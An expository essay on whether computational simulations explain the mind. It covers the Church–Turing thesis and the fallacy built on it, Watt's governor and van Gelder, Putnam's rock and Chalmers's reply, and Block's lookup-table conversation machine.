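# Simulation and explanation in cognitive science: when does a computational model explain the mind?

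## What it means to be simulable in principle, and what an explanation must do

Cognitive science studies how people and animals perceive, remember, reason and act. Much of the field uses computational models, which are programs or sets of equations run on a computer to represent some system. Many people think a computer could, in principle, simulate a whole mind or brain this way. Philosophers and psychologists have disputed since the 1960s whether such a simulation would also explain the mind.

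In a memory test, a person studies a list of twenty words and ten minutes later writes down the fourteen she remembers. A program given the same list prints the same fourteen words. If the program stores words, loses some over time and retrieves the rest much as she does, psychologists may learn a good deal about memory from it. But the programmer may have just copied her answers into the program. The output would be the same in either case, so finding out what the program reveals about memory requires examining how it produces the words.

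### Turing machines and what they can compute

The idea that a computer could simulate a mind draws on a mathematical account of computing that Alan Turing published in 1936. A Turing machine is an abstract device that follows a finite table of rules to read and write symbols on an unlimited tape. *The Computational Theory of Mind*, in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, describes a tape divided into cells and a scanner that sits on one cell at a time. The machine is always in one of finitely many internal states, and its next step depends only on that state and the symbol under the scanner. For each combination, the table gives an operation (write a symbol, erase one, or move one cell left or right) and the next state.

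A table can be very short. If a number is written as a row of strokes and the scanner starts on the leftmost one, two rules are enough to add one. On a stroke, the scanner moves right, and on a blank, it writes a stroke and stops. Turing also proved that a single "universal" machine can mimic any other Turing machine if its tape carries a coded copy of that machine's table. Ordinary computers are universal in this sense until they run out of memory.

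A function pairs each input with one output, as squaring pairs 3 with 9. A function is computable if some Turing machine produces the right output for every input after finitely many steps. Most functions are not computable, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computation in Physical Systems* explains, because there are more functions than machines. Every machine has a finite table of instructions, so a mathematician could in principle list all the computable functions on whole numbers as f₁, f₂, f₃ and so on. The function whose value at n is fₙ(n) + 1 is not on the list, because it differs from each fₙ at n. The same argument applies to any list, so no list can contain all the functions on whole numbers. A well-known uncomputable function pairs n with 1 if the nth Turing machine eventually stops, and with 0 if it runs for ever.

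The Church–Turing thesis connects this mathematics with what people can do. Turing and the American logician Alonzo Church independently sought to define precisely the informal notion of a step-by-step method, meaning a finite list of exact instructions that a person with pencil and paper could follow, without insight or ingenuity, to a result in finitely many steps. The thesis is that a Turing machine can calculate anything that such a method can. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Church-Turing Thesis*, logicians accept it largely because a Turing machine can carry out every such calculation they have examined, and because several very different definitions of calculability picked out exactly the same functions. Turing thought that the thesis could rest only on appeals to intuition, but Saul Kripke and others have since argued that it can be proved.

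The thesis concerns people calculating by rote, and brains do much more than that. The same encyclopedia entry therefore separates it from the "simulation thesis", the claim that a Turing machine can simulate any process that has a mathematical description. The simulation thesis does not follow from Church's and Turing's work, although philosophers as far apart as John Searle and Paul and Patricia Churchland have treated it as a consequence. A brain whose full description required a non-computable function would be a counterexample, and neuroscience has not advanced far enough to rule one out. In *Computationalism, the Church–Turing Thesis, and the Church–Turing Fallacy*, Piccinini (2007) describes the related mistake of inferring from the Church–Turing thesis that the brain computes, but he sees little reason to expect a brain that would be a counterexample. Designs for machines that would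 compute non-computable functions rely on exotic physics, such as unusual structures of space and time, and neurons are small and ordinary by comparison. It is therefore a reasonable bet that a computer could simulate the brain, but nobody has proved it.

A system is simulable in principle if some program, given unlimited time and memory, would reproduce the system's behaviour to a stated accuracy. Piccinini points out that if a simulation may differ from the system by any amount, then every system is simulable and the claim is empty. Where a system behaves partly at random, a program can give the possible courses of events but cannot predict which one will happen. Where a system is chaotic, a tiny error in the starting values grows exponentially, and the program's output soon diverges from the behaviour of the particular system it was tracking. In the memory test, reproducing the exact words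 that one person recalls on one afternoon is a much stricter standard than matching the average number that a group recalls, for which a few equations may be enough.

### Same answers, same changes, same procedure

People use the word "simulation" for at least three different achievements, and arguments about the mind often slide from one to another.

Two systems that give the same outputs for the same inputs are weakly equivalent, a term that the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Computational Theory of Mind* traces to the philosopher Jerry Fodor. They are strongly equivalent if they also reach those outputs by the same procedure, and Fodor considered only strong equivalence explanatory. For example, one program might find 37 × 24 by long multiplication, multiplying 37 by 4 and by 20 and adding the results, while another adds up twenty-four copies of 37. Both print 888, but the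 second program slows down much more as the numbers grow, and a slip in a single step produces a different sort of wrong answer in each. A psychologist could use such delays and errors to work out which method a child was using, even if the child always got the right answer in the end.

Much scientific simulation instead aims to approximate how a system changes over time. Irvine, in *Simulation in computational neuroscience*, adopts the philosopher Wendy Parker's definition of a simulation as a time-ordered sequence of states that represents another such sequence. The program starts from the system's state at one moment, calculates its state a moment later, and repeats the process from there. Scientists need this technique because most equations for changing systems can't be solved to give a formula for the state at any chosen time. Piccinini describes two common methods. One steps through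 the equations numerically, with known limits on the error. The other divides the system into cells, each of which changes according to the states of its neighbours.

A simulation of this sort could track the electrical activity of a person's neurons while she studies the word list. The program would be calculating with equations that describe neurons, but that would not imply that the neurons themselves were calculating anything.

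### Computational models and computational explanations

A weather forecasting program, for example, divides the atmosphere into boxes and calculates the temperature, pressure and wind in each, one time step after another. It does this without producing any wind or rain, and the success of its forecasts is no reason to think that the atmosphere computes too. The same is true of computer models of rivers, ecosystems and planets.

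A computational explanation involves the stronger claim that a system does what it does because it carries out certain computations. A shop till shows 12 when the cashier enters 5 and 7 because the till adds. Piccinini (2007), in *Computational Modelling vs. Computational Explanation*, distinguishes this claim from the mere use of a computer to model something. The computational theory of mind is the hypothesis that minds are like tills, and unlike the weather, in that computations inside them produce remembering, reasoning and other mental processes. A computer model of memory can succeed whether or not this hypothesis is true.

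A model can explain a system that does not compute. Richmond, in *How Computation Explains*, uses weather models as examples of models that often predict without describing the processes responsible. But *Simulation and understanding in the study of weather and climate* (Parker, 2014) shows how meteorologists also use simulations to stand in for observations, to test physical hypotheses and to run experiments on model atmospheres. A storm model may well explain a storm, but the explanation is in terms of heat, moisture and pressure, and computation is used only as a method.

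On the simplest view, a physical object computes if someone can match its successive states with the steps of a computation. Richmond uses a rock to illustrate the problem with this view. If we label the rock's states in three successive seconds "5", "7" and "12", it has added 5 and 7. If that counts as computing, computational explanation fails. A brain would perform the computations in every rival theory of it, so no evidence could favour one theory over another. A rock would also add as well as a brain does, so adding could not explain why people can do arithmetic and rocks cannot.

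Most philosophers respond that computing takes more than a match between an object's states and those of a computation. David Chalmers requires that each state cause the next and that separate components of the object correspond to components of the computation. Piccinini requires that the object have computing as its function, which tills do and stomachs do not. Richmond argues instead that cognitive scientists borrow the concepts of computer science to describe causes in the brain, much as researchers borrow models of viruses to describe the spread of disinformation, and that they need no theory of what a computer is to do so. On each of these views, the labels on the rock are worthless because nothing about the rock determines what it would have done with a 6, whereas a till that receives 6 and 7 shows 13.

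### What an explanation has to deliver

A description can be accurate without explaining anything. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Scientific Explanation* gives the example of a field guide to birds, which may describe a species' appearance perfectly without explaining its development or behaviour. A model that merely fits a set of data often explains nothing either. Modellers adjust some of its parameters until the output matches results they already have, and a model with enough adjustable parameters will match almost any data, including chance patterns.

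Predicting new data is a harder test, since nobody can adjust a model to results that do not yet exist, but predicting is still not the same as explaining. In a passage that Richmond quotes, Herbert Simon and Allen Newell, who wrote some of the first programs meant to model human problem-solving, illustrate the difference with a conjuring trick in which an audience that can predict the rabbit's appearance still wants to know how it got into the hat. Nguyen argues that prediction mainly requires a model to keep working across different domains, while a researcher who wants an explanation also has to deal with rival hypotheses that would produce the same results and with models whose workings are hard to interpret.

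A barometer predicts storms, yet nobody could prevent a storm by holding the needle still. The philosopher James Woodward built an account of causal explanation around this kind of failure. An intervention is a change that someone makes to one part of a system to see what else changes, and it has to affect the outcome through that part alone. On Woodward's interventionist account, an explanation must answer "what if things had been different" questions: how would the outcome have changed under such interventions? Hitchcock and Woodward (2003), in *Explanatory Generalizations, Part II*, give the example of a plant whose height Y depends on the water X₁ and the fertiliser X₂ that it receives:

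Y = a₁X₁ + a₂X₂ + U

a₁ and a₂ are fixed numbers, and U stands for unknown influences. If one more unit of water would make the plant taller by about a₁, the equation explains the plant's height, though not very deeply. It breaks down if the gardener gives the plant a whole season's water on the last day. A jet of water that damages the plant is a different problem, because it affects the height by another route and so is not a proper intervention on the amount of water. A theory of the plant's physiology would presumably hold under many more changes, which is why Hitchcock and Woodward count it as a deeper explanation.

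*An interventionist approach to psychological explanation* (Rescorla, 2018) defends the same standard for psychology, where the things to vary include mental states as well as stimuli. For the memory test, one would ask what the person would have recalled if the list had been twice as long, if the words had sounded alike, or if she had paid less attention to the first half. The program with the copied answer sheet cannot predict recall in any of these cases.

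Even a correct answer to such questions can leave out how the effect comes about. Doctors can learn from a randomised trial that a drug causes recovery without learning what the drug does in the body. A mechanistic explanation fills this gap by showing how a system's parts, their activities and their organisation produce the phenomenon. *Causal Approaches to Scientific Explanation*, in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, gives the example of a nerve impulse. The parts include the cell membrane, the charged atoms on either side of it and the channels that let them through, and the organisation includes the order in which the channels open and close.

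Philosophers disagree about how much mechanistic detail an explanation needs. Alan Hodgkin and Andrew Huxley's model of the nerve impulse gave the channels a role but left out the molecular machinery that opens and shuts them, so the philosopher Carl Craver concluded that it was only a sketch of a mechanism. Critics reply that omitting detail doesn't always weaken an explanation and sometimes improves it. The model-to-mechanism mapping requirement (3M) formalizes the mechanistic demand by requiring elements of an explanatory model to correspond to parts, activities or causal relations of the mechanism.

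Scientists also want to understand something, and a program can run without error and not help them do so. Durán (2017), in *Varying the explanatory span*, argues that a simulation model explains the results of the simulation, and that scientists gain theoretical and practical understanding from this. If that is right, the programmer can explain why the memory program printed fourteen words, but needs separate grounds for thinking that the person works as the program does in order to explain why the person remembered fourteen.

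### How-possibly explanations, idealisations and Marr's levels

Without such grounds, the program is at best a how-possibly explanation, which describes a way something could come about without evidence that it does come about that way. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of an atomic bomb, which would have been sufficient to kill President Kennedy but does not explain his assassination. How-possibly explanations are still useful, particularly early on, because they refute the claim that no mechanism could produce the phenomenon and give experimenters something to test.

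All models also contain idealisations, which are deliberate omissions or distortions. The Turing machine is an idealised model of a person calculating, with a tape that never runs out. The philosopher of science Michael Strevens argues that a falsehood in a model is harmless if it concerns something that makes no difference to the phenomenon. For example, the exact path of each splinter of glass is irrelevant to why a stone broke a window. On this view, critics who object that a model of memory leaves out the chemistry of neurons must show that the chemistry affects what people recall.

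In a 1982 book, the vision scientist David Marr distinguished three questions about a system, known in cognitive science as Marr's levels: what it computes and why, what procedure it uses, and what physical form it takes. A cash register, for example, computes sums because shopkeepers need totals. It might add digits from right to left and carry, and it might be made of gears or transistors. Two systems are weakly equivalent if they compute the same thing, and strongly equivalent if they also use the same procedure, even if they are made of different things. Advocates of mechanistic explanation object that Marr's scheme allows any procedure that could perform the task, whether or not the system uses it.

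The eight cases that follow run from a steam-engine governor to a language model that predicts choices in psychology experiments. The same four questions apply to each:

1. What does the model reproduce? It might be a total, a whole pattern of errors and delays, or the course of events inside the system.
2. What does it predict on new data, meaning data that played no part in building or adjusting it?
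3. What would happen, according to the model, under an intervention, and does that happen when someone carries the intervention out?
4. What in the model corresponds to what in the system, and what is the evidence for the correspondence?

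## A steam-engine governor: simulated by a computer without being one

*Homeostasis and Causal Control* (Weinberger, 2025) describes an engineering problem in steam-powered mills. Looms needed a steady speed, but an engine's speed depends on its steam supply and its workload, and both vary. One engine could drive several looms, so connecting another would slow down the rest. A worker at the steam valve might react too slowly. In the late eighteenth century, James Watt solved the problem with the centrifugal governor, which adapted a technology from windmills.

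The engine turns a vertical spindle from which two hinged arms hang, each with a metal ball at its end. When the engine speeds up, the balls swing outwards and the arms rise. A linkage from the arms then partly closes the steam valve, which slows the engine. When the engine runs too slowly, the arms drop and the valve opens.

The governor became a standard example in cognitive science because of a 1995 paper by the philosopher Timothy van Gelder, "What might cognition be, if not computation?" Van Gelder compared Watt's device with an imaginary computational governor that would do the same job. As Bechtel, in *Representations and Cognitive Explanations*, reports, it would work in a cycle:

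1. Measure how fast the flywheel is turning.
2. Compare this with the speed the operator wants.
3. If they match, go back to step 1. If not, measure the steam pressure, calculate how much it has to change, and calculate how far to move the valve.
4. Move the valve, then go back to step 1.

A computational governor would have separate components for measuring, calculating and adjusting, each passing its results to the next. Van Gelder argued that in Watt's governor, the arms and the engine affect each other continuously, so there is no moment at which measurement ends and calculation begins. He suggested that minds might resemble Watt's governor more than Turing machines. Psychologists were already modelling human movement with equations of the same general type as those that describe the governor.

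If the computational governor measured the engine's speed often enough, the two governors could be close to weakly equivalent, since they would set the valve nearly the same way at the same speeds. They would not be strongly equivalent. An engineer could tell them apart by making the engine surge just after a measurement. Watt's arms would start to rise at once, but the computational governor would not respond until its next measurement.

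### The arm's equation and a program that runs it

The physicist James Clerk Maxwell published a mathematical analysis of governors in 1868. Van Gelder used a simplified textbook equation for the arm:

d²θ/dt² = (nω)² cos θ sin θ − (g/l) sin θ − r dθ/dt

θ is the angle between the arm and the vertical, ω is the speed of the engine, and n is the gearing, so the spindle turns at speed nω. l is the length of the arm, g is the acceleration due to gravity (9.81 metres per second per second), and r measures friction at the hinge. The left-hand side is the arm's angular acceleration. On the right, the first term is the outward effect of the rotation, the second is the pull of gravity back towards the vertical, and the third is friction, which slows the arm in either direction.

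Once the arm has settled, its velocity and acceleration are both zero. The friction term disappears, and the remaining two terms must balance:

(nω)² cos θ sin θ = (g/l) sin θ

Dividing both sides by (nω)² sin θ gives the angle at which a raised arm comes to rest:

cos θ = g/(l n²ω²)

If the arm is half a metre long and the spindle turns at 6 radians per second, slightly less than one full turn per second, the cosine of the arm's angle from the vertical is 9.81/(0.5 × 36), or 0.545, so the arm settles at about 57 degrees. At 7 radians per second it settles at about 66 degrees. Below about 4.4 radians per second the formula gives a value greater than 1, which no cosine can have, and the arm hangs straight down.

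This is a good explanation by the standards of the previous section. Every term in the equation corresponds to a force on a real part of the device, and the equation makes definite predictions about interventions, which anyone with a workshop could check. At the lower speed, an arm one metre long would settle at about 74 degrees instead of 57. The mass of the balls is not in the equation, so heavier balls should settle at the same angle, as long as the linkage weighs little.

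To follow the arm on its way to the new angle, a computer works in small steps of time. Weinberger gives the two rules that it needs. If v is the arm's velocity, a is the acceleration from the equation above, and Δt is the length of a step, then:

new θ = θ + v Δt

new v = v + a Δt

Suppose the arm is at rest at 57 degrees when the spindle's speed jumps from 6 to 7 radians per second and stays there. Let r be 2 per second and each step last a hundredth of a second. The program first calculates an acceleration of about 5.9 radians per second per second, which gives a new velocity of 0.059 radians per second. The angle stays the same in this step because the old velocity was zero. In the second step the angle grows by 0.0006 radians, and the program recalculates the acceleration from the new values. After ten steps the simulated arm has risen by about 1.4 degrees. It then swings past 66 degrees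 and settles back to about that angle within several seconds.

The computer stores numbers for the angle and the velocity, multiplies them, and replaces them a hundred times per simulated second. The governor does none of this. Its balls move outwards because the spindle is whirling them round. If the programmer shortens the time step to a thousandth of a second, the computer does ten times as much work to cover the same period, but the governor has no time steps to change. The program shows that the governor can be simulated, just as a similar program would show that a swinging gate can be.

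The example also leaves out half of the device, because it holds the speed at 7 radians per second, while in a working engine the rising arm would reduce the speed. A second equation covers this:

I dω/dt = P₁ − P

I is the rotational inertia, P₁ is the turning force from the steam, and P is the opposing force from the workload. P₁ depends on the valve, and therefore on the angle of the arm. When the speed is steady, the two forces must be equal.

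Weinberger corrects the usual description of the governor as a device that keeps an engine's speed constant. A heavier workload needs more steam. The valve opens further only if the arms hang lower, and they hang lower only if the engine turns more slowly. The engine must therefore settle at a slightly lower speed when it drives more looms. A governor that held the speed constant could not work, because its arms would never move. Weinberger concludes that the governor mainly matches the supply of steam to the work.

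The effect of an intervention on the governor depends on whether it leaves the feedback loop intact. If an experimenter uses an outside motor to hold the engine at a fixed speed, the arms stay at a fixed angle, the valve stays where it is, and the governor no longer adjusts the steam supply to the workload. If the experimenter changes the workload instead, the loop remains intact and the steam supply adjusts.

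### Smooth equations and separate steps

The arm's equation treats the engine's speed as a fixed number, while the engine's equation treats it as a changing quantity. Weinberger and Allen (2022), in *Static-Dynamic Hybridity in Dynamical Models of Cognition*, point out that van Gelder paid little attention to this choice, even though his analysis depends on it. For each of a series of moments, the modeller works out where the arm would settle if the speed stayed constant, and then lets the speed change. Because the modeller decides what to hold fixed, Weinberger and Allen warn against drawing conclusions about a system from the form of its equations. In particular, smooth equations do not prove that a system has no separate steps.

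They support this with a simulated creature that Phattanasri, Chiel and Beer reported in 2007. The creature encountered two smells and two kinds of food, and had to open its mouth only for the edible kind. The smell that went with edible food occasionally switched without warning. The researchers used simulated evolution to produce small neural networks that could cope with this, and the simplest successful network had three neurons. Continuous equations described its activity completely. But its states at the end of each smell and each reward fell into distinct clusters, and the moves between clusters formed a finite-state machine, a device with a limited number of states and a table that gives the next state for each input. The equations and the table both described the network accurately.

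Van Gelder's contrast between dynamical and computational systems is less sharp than it looks, because an equation like the governor's might describe a brain very well even if the brain computes.

### Does the arm's angle represent the engine's speed?

Van Gelder also claimed that the governor works without representations, meaning internal states that stand in for something else. Bechtel disagrees. He holds that a state represents something if it carries information about that thing and another part of the system uses the state for that reason. The speed of the flywheel cannot move the valve directly, so Watt added the arms to turn the speed into an angle, which the linkage can use. Anyone explaining the governor to a beginner would first point out that the angle registers the speed.

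One of van Gelder's arguments was that the angle of the arms does not correlate properly with the engine's speed, because the arms lag behind whenever the speed is changing. Bechtel replies that representations can be late or wrong and still be representations. If a radiation alarm has only ever given false alarms, its ringing still represents a leak. Van Gelder's main argument was that the angle and the speed determine each other at every moment, a relationship too subtle to describe as one thing standing for another. Bechtel sees no conflict, because the angle can stand in for the speed and also change it through the valve.

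Bechtel seems to be right that the angle of the governor's arms represents the engine's speed, but that does not make the governor a computer. The height of the mercury in a thermometer carries information about temperature, yet the thermometer does not calculate anything. Van Gelder was wrong to assume that representation, computation, step-by-step cycles and specialised components normally come together. Watt's governor also has specialised components. Bechtel identifies three, which work by steam pressure, centrifugal force and mechanical linkage, and he explains the device mechanistically by showing how they interact.

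Eliasmith (1997), in *Computation and Dynamical Models of Mind*, doubts that we can learn much about minds from the governor. Mathematicians have proved which other formal systems are equivalent to the Turing machine, a mathematical object, but the governor is a single physical device, and van Gelder gave no test for deciding whether a brain is relevantly similar to it. Eliasmith also objects that van Gelder used "computation" only for the manipulation of symbols by rules. Researchers who model the mind with neural networks reject that picture of thinking but still believe that brains compute. And when van Gelder discussed human minds, he allowed dynamical models to contain representations, which in Eliasmith's view gave up much of what had made the governor distinctive.

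Another difference between governors and people is that the governor's arms are always physically connected to the engine whose speed they track, while someone planning next year's holiday is thinking about a place that currently has no effect on her. Bechtel mentions Andy Clark and Josefa Toribio's argument that such tasks require richer representations than the governor's, but adds that many tasks that seem to require them may not.

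The governor is still useful as a counterexample. A computer could do its job and can simulate it as closely as an engineer is likely to want, but the governor itself works without computing. So a successful simulation of a brain is not enough to show that the brain computes.

### The Church–Turing fallacy

Some writers have tried to supply the missing step with the Church–Turing thesis. They argue that the brain is a physical mechanism, that a Turing machine can compute anything computable, and that the brain must therefore be a computer, or at least something a Turing machine can simulate. Copeland, in *Turing's O-machines, Searle, Penrose and the Brain*, named this the Church–Turing fallacy. The thesis is only about people calculating by rote. It applies to the brain only if what neurons do falls within the range of such calculations, which these writers assume without showing.

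Piccinini accepts a more modest argument. If the brain computes in the ordinary step-by-step sense, the thesis implies that some Turing machine computes the same functions. We could then infer what sort of computer the brain is, but only if we already knew that it was one. He finds perhaps the earliest example of the fallacy in a 1951 paper by the mathematician John von Neumann, who argued that a network of idealised neurons could produce any behaviour that can be described completely and unambiguously.

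A complete description is not enough, however. The function that records which Turing machines eventually stop follows an exact rule but is uncomputable. It is a counterexample to Paul and Patricia Churchland's 1990 claim that a standard computer with enough time and memory can compute "any rule-governed input–output function". Copeland also draws on the O-machine, which Turing introduced in his doctoral thesis. It is a Turing machine with one or more extra operations, each of which gives the values of a non-computable function. Turing called the component responsible an "oracle" and did not say how it might work. An O-machine follows a finite program one step at a time, yet some O-machines do things that no ordinary Turing machine can simulate. Nobody has built one or has evidence of one in the brain, but Copeland argues that only evidence could rule one out.

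The argument is stronger if it relies on a claim about physical systems instead of the Church–Turing thesis. Piccinini distinguishes two such claims. The modest physical thesis is that a Turing machine can compute any function that a computing mechanism computes. This is plausible, at least for machines that people could build and use, but it applies only to things that compute, and it leaves open whether the weather, the solar system or the brain does.

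The bold physical thesis drops this restriction and covers every function whose values a physical system generates, whether by computing or in some other way. If true, it would apply to stomachs, storms and Watt's governor as well as the brain. To explain what is special about remembering and reasoning, people proposed that the mind computes, but a sense of "computes" that includes digestion cannot explain this.

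Piccinini also thinks that the bold thesis is false, or at least very hard to state. A genuinely random process is not Turing-computable. Even when chance plays no part, physicists usually describe systems with quantities that vary continuously, such as the angle of the arm. A continuous quantity has more possible values than there are strings of symbols for a Turing machine to work on. Mathematicians have extended the theory of computation to continuous quantities in several ways. But in the two extensions that Piccinini considers, every function from strings to strings becomes computable, including those that Turing machines cannot compute, so neither extension agrees with Turing's theory.

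Judson Webb made another attempt in 1980. He argued that humans have finitely many internal states and can tell apart only finitely many situations, which would make them equivalent to machines with finite tables. Turing had made similar assumptions, but only about a person doing a calculation, who must not confuse one state or symbol with another. Piccinini replies that these assumptions about calculation imply nothing about the same person walking or listening to music, and that neuroscientists routinely use equations that give neurons uncountably many states.

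### How close a simulation has to be

People who say that a Turing machine can simulate everything may only mean that it can approximate everything. Piccinini argues that this claim is trivial on a loose standard and false on a strict one. If any amount of error is allowed, a program that always prints "57 degrees" approximates the governor, and it also approximates the brain if we label its output suitably. A strict standard requires the program to predict the course of any particular system, to within a fixed error, for as long as the system lasts. Chance and chaos, which the previous section described, both produce exceptions under that standard, even if the program has unlimited time and memory.

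Better measurements do little to improve predictions of a chaotic system, because errors grow exponentially. If the error grows tenfold every second, a starting measurement a thousand times more accurate adds only three seconds of useful prediction. In the governor's arm, errors disappear when the spindle turns at a fixed speed. If a program starts the simulated arm at 50 degrees when the real arm is at 60, and the spindle turns at 7 radians per second, both end up at 66 degrees. Chaos in continuous systems of this kind requires at least three changing quantities that interact in a sufficiently complicated way. The arm has only two, its angle and its velocity, while a brain has vastly more.

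Many useful standards lie in between, such as matching the average rate at which neurons fire. Piccinini concludes that the right degree of accuracy depends largely on the modeller's goal. The question of whether a brain can be approximated has no single answer until someone specifies which of its properties have to match, and how closely.

### What a simulated brain would settle

In *Is the Brain a Digital Computer?*, John Searle separates the question of whether a digital computer can simulate what the brain does from the questions of whether the mind is a program and whether the brain itself is a digital computer. He thinks the answer to the first is obviously yes, but only in the sense in which a computer can simulate the weather, the New York stock market or air traffic over Latin America, and he thinks very little follows from it.

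Searle uses his Chinese room argument to deny that the mind is a program. He argues that a person who knows no Chinese could follow a program for answering questions in Chinese and still not understand a word. He concludes that a program cannot be enough for understanding. He treats the remaining question, about the brain, as separate from the other two.

Searle derives his first answer from the Church–Turing thesis, so Copeland uses him as an example of the fallacy. But the comparison with the weather does not depend on that derivation. Even if neuroscientists proved that a computer could simulate every neuron, the proof would not show whether the brain computes or works more like a governor.

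Daniel Dennett offered a reason to think that psychologists, at least, have to describe the mind in computational terms. A theory that explains how people see by putting a little observer, or homunculus, inside the head explains nothing, because the observer's own sight needs explaining. Dennett argued in 1978 that psychologists can avoid this problem only by breaking each ability down into smaller ones until they reach tasks that need no intelligence. The Church–Turing thesis covers just these tasks, which "any fool can do". If the thesis is true, a Turing machine could carry out every basic task in an acceptable psychological theory.

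Piccinini agrees that this works for theories that consist of procedures. If a psychologist proposed a procedure that no Turing machine could follow, and could not say how people follow it, the theory would still contain a homunculus. But a theory can also explain an ability by describing parts and what they do, without any procedure. The governor's arms rise without intelligence and without following instructions. The psychologist Fred Attneave had already stated the ban on homunculi in 1961 without mentioning computation. Dennett is right that explanations have to end in something unintelligent, but it does not have to be a step in a program.

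### Putnam's rock and Searle's wall

All of these arguments assume that computing differs from merely being simulated. Hilary Putnam challenged that assumption in 1988 with what he presented as a proof that every ordinary physical object carries out every computation of a certain type. His construction is more general than the previous section's example of a rock that "adds" because someone has labelled its states. Chalmers (1996) goes through Putnam's construction in detail in *Does a Rock Implement Every Finite-State Automaton?*

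Suppose a finite-state machine with no inputs switches back and forth between two states, A and B. Suppose also that we watch a rock from 12:00 to 12:07 and divide the time into seven one-minute periods. Light and gravity from outside keep altering the rock slightly, so its exact physical state is never the same twice. We can define "a" as every physical state the rock is in during the first, third, fifth and seventh minutes, and "b" as every state it is in during the second, fourth and sixth. The rock then goes through a, b, a, b, a, b, a, just as the machine goes through A, B, A, B, A, B, A. The same method would work for a machine with any number of states.

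Searle similarly claimed that the wall behind him was running WordStar, an early word processor, because some pattern in the movements of its molecules has the same structure as the program. A big enough wall would be running any program, including whatever program the brain is supposed to run. If so, saying that the brain computes would be true but pointless.

Chalmers replies that Putnam's rock only matches a record of what the machine did on one occasion. To carry out a computation, an object's being in state a must reliably lead to state b. The rock fails this test because a slightly different gust of wind after 12:01 might have put it into a state that is neither a nor b. The computation also constrains states that the object never enters. If the machine's table includes a rule that C leads to D, the rock must have a possible state that counts as C and would have led to D. Putnam's construction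 does not provide one.

Chalmers then shows that these requirements are still too easy to meet. His example is an object with a clock, which reliably goes through a long series of states, and a dial, which stays wherever someone sets it. He matches the clock's states while the dial is at 1 with the machine's run. If the machine has a state that never comes up in this run, he matches it with the clock's first state when the dial is at 2, and continues from there. Every rule in the table then has a reliable physical counterpart. Under these requirements, a rock with a small clock and a few marks on it would implement every finite-state machine without inputs.

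Chalmers's solution is to require more structure. *A Computational Foundation for the Study of Cognition* (Chalmers, 2012; written in 1993) describes machines whose overall state consists of many separate components. Each component has to correspond to its own part of the physical object, and each part's next state has to depend on the other parts in the way the rules specify. For example, a counter made of three lamps has eight on-and-off patterns, which are easy to match to eight states of a rock. But if somebody switches one lamp by hand, a real counter carries on from the new number. Nobody can make the same change to the rock, because no part of it corresponds to a single lamp.

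The requirement quickly becomes demanding. A machine with 1,000 components, each with ten possible values, has 10¹⁰⁰⁰ states, and its rules fix what must follow each one. Chalmers calculates that an arbitrary assignment of physical states would satisfy all the rules with a probability of less than one in 10¹⁰⁰⁰ raised to the power 10¹⁰⁰⁰. He admits that nobody can strictly prove that a wall fails to meet the requirement, since every proton might have endless hidden structure, but there is no reason to believe that protons do.

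Bishop (2002) disputes that unused possibilities matter. *Counterfactuals cannot count* defends a weaker version of Putnam's result, in which every open physical system matches the steps that a program goes through on one particular input over a limited time. Bishop uses this result to argue against the idea that computation could explain feelings and visual experiences. Even if that argument succeeds, the result doesn't help explain an ability, because a person who can add could have added other numbers, and a match with a single run leaves that out. A forum post, *Refuting Searle's wall, Putnam's rock, and Johnson's popcorn*, points out that the steps of any computation can also be matched with the numbers 1, 2, 3 and so on. Such a matching only lists the steps, so whoever draws it up has already done the computing.

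Searle expected a stricter definition of computation to rule out the wall, but he thought the real problem would remain. Being a 0 or a 1 is not a physical property like mass. A voltage counts as a 1 only because someone treats it as one, so nobody could discover that the brain is a computer the way people discovered that the heart is a pump. Chalmers can grant that people choose the labels. Once they have, it is a matter of fact whether the object's parts affect one another as the rules require, and an experimenter can test this by changing one part and watching the others.

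Paul Schweizer sides with Searle on this point and thinks Chalmers's causal condition is too strict. In *Computation in Physical Systems: a Normative Mapping Account* (2019), he works through a small Turing machine by hand, writing down the tape after each step. The written lines are a clear case of computation, yet no line causes the next. A defender of Chalmers could answer that the person writing is part of the system and would have written something else if the tape had been different. Schweizer replies that the causes inside a person are hopelessly complicated and that there is no reason to expect them to mirror the machine's table. He concludes that computation is a matter of human convention, and that scientifically plausible versions of the computational theory of mind are compatible with this view.

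On Chalmers's account, every physical system, including Watt's governor and a stomach, implements some computation, if only one with a single state. He does not think this makes the idea of implementing a computation empty. A desktop computer could carry out any computation that a stomach does without digesting any food, so the computation is not what makes digestion happen. Similarly, a laptop running the equation for the governor's arm does not slow down any engine. Chalmers believes that minds are different, and that anything with the right causal organisation would think, whatever it was made of. Piccinini holds that the only way to find out whether computation explains our mental abilities is to study how neurons work.

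## Programs that give the same answers: a lookup table and the search of short-term memory

Alan Turing proposed a test in which a judge types messages to a person and a machine and tries to tell which is which. In *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981), the philosopher Ned Block describes a machine that would pass this test by looking up its replies in stored conversations. A large team of programmers lists every conversation that could be typed in an hour with sensible replies on one side. To keep the replies consistent, they might work out what Block's Aunt Bertha would say. When the judge types a sentence, the machine finds a stored conversation that begins with it and prints the next line. When the judge types again, the machine finds one that begins with all three lines so far and prints the fourth.

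Even a short exchange needs an enormous table. Suppose the judge can use only the 26 letters and the space bar, and types a single message of 100 keystrokes. There are 27¹⁰⁰ possible messages, or about 10¹⁴³, far more than the roughly 10⁸⁰ atoms in the observable universe. Most are gibberish, but Aunt Bertha would reply to gibberish too, so each needs an entry. To calculate the number of hour-long conversations, Block starts from the psychologist George Miller's estimate that English has about 10³⁰ grammatical sentences of twenty words. If 10¹⁵ of those make sense and a conversation contains a hundred of them, the table must store 10¹⁵⁰⁰ conversations.

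The machine does better than the rock whose states someone has labelled as a computation, since it has a suitable reply to anything the judge might have typed. But it doesn't explain why Aunt Bertha changes the subject whenever money comes up. In the table, the entry after "money" is simply about the weather. If anyone can explain why, the programmers who chose that entry can. The table also has nothing that corresponds to her memory or attention, so it can't be used to predict what she would have said if she had been tired or had misheard the question.

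### What Block concludes about intelligence

Block himself was arguing against the view that intelligence is just the capacity to respond sensibly to whatever anyone says. He thinks his machine has this capacity but only "the intelligence of a toaster". If it makes a clever pun, one of the programmers thought of that pun. Block compares it to a man who plays two chess grandmasters at once and relays each one's moves to the other. The man's play is brilliant, but it isn't evidence that he can play chess. Block concludes that whether behaviour is intelligent depends partly on the information processing that produces it, a doctrine he calls psychologism.

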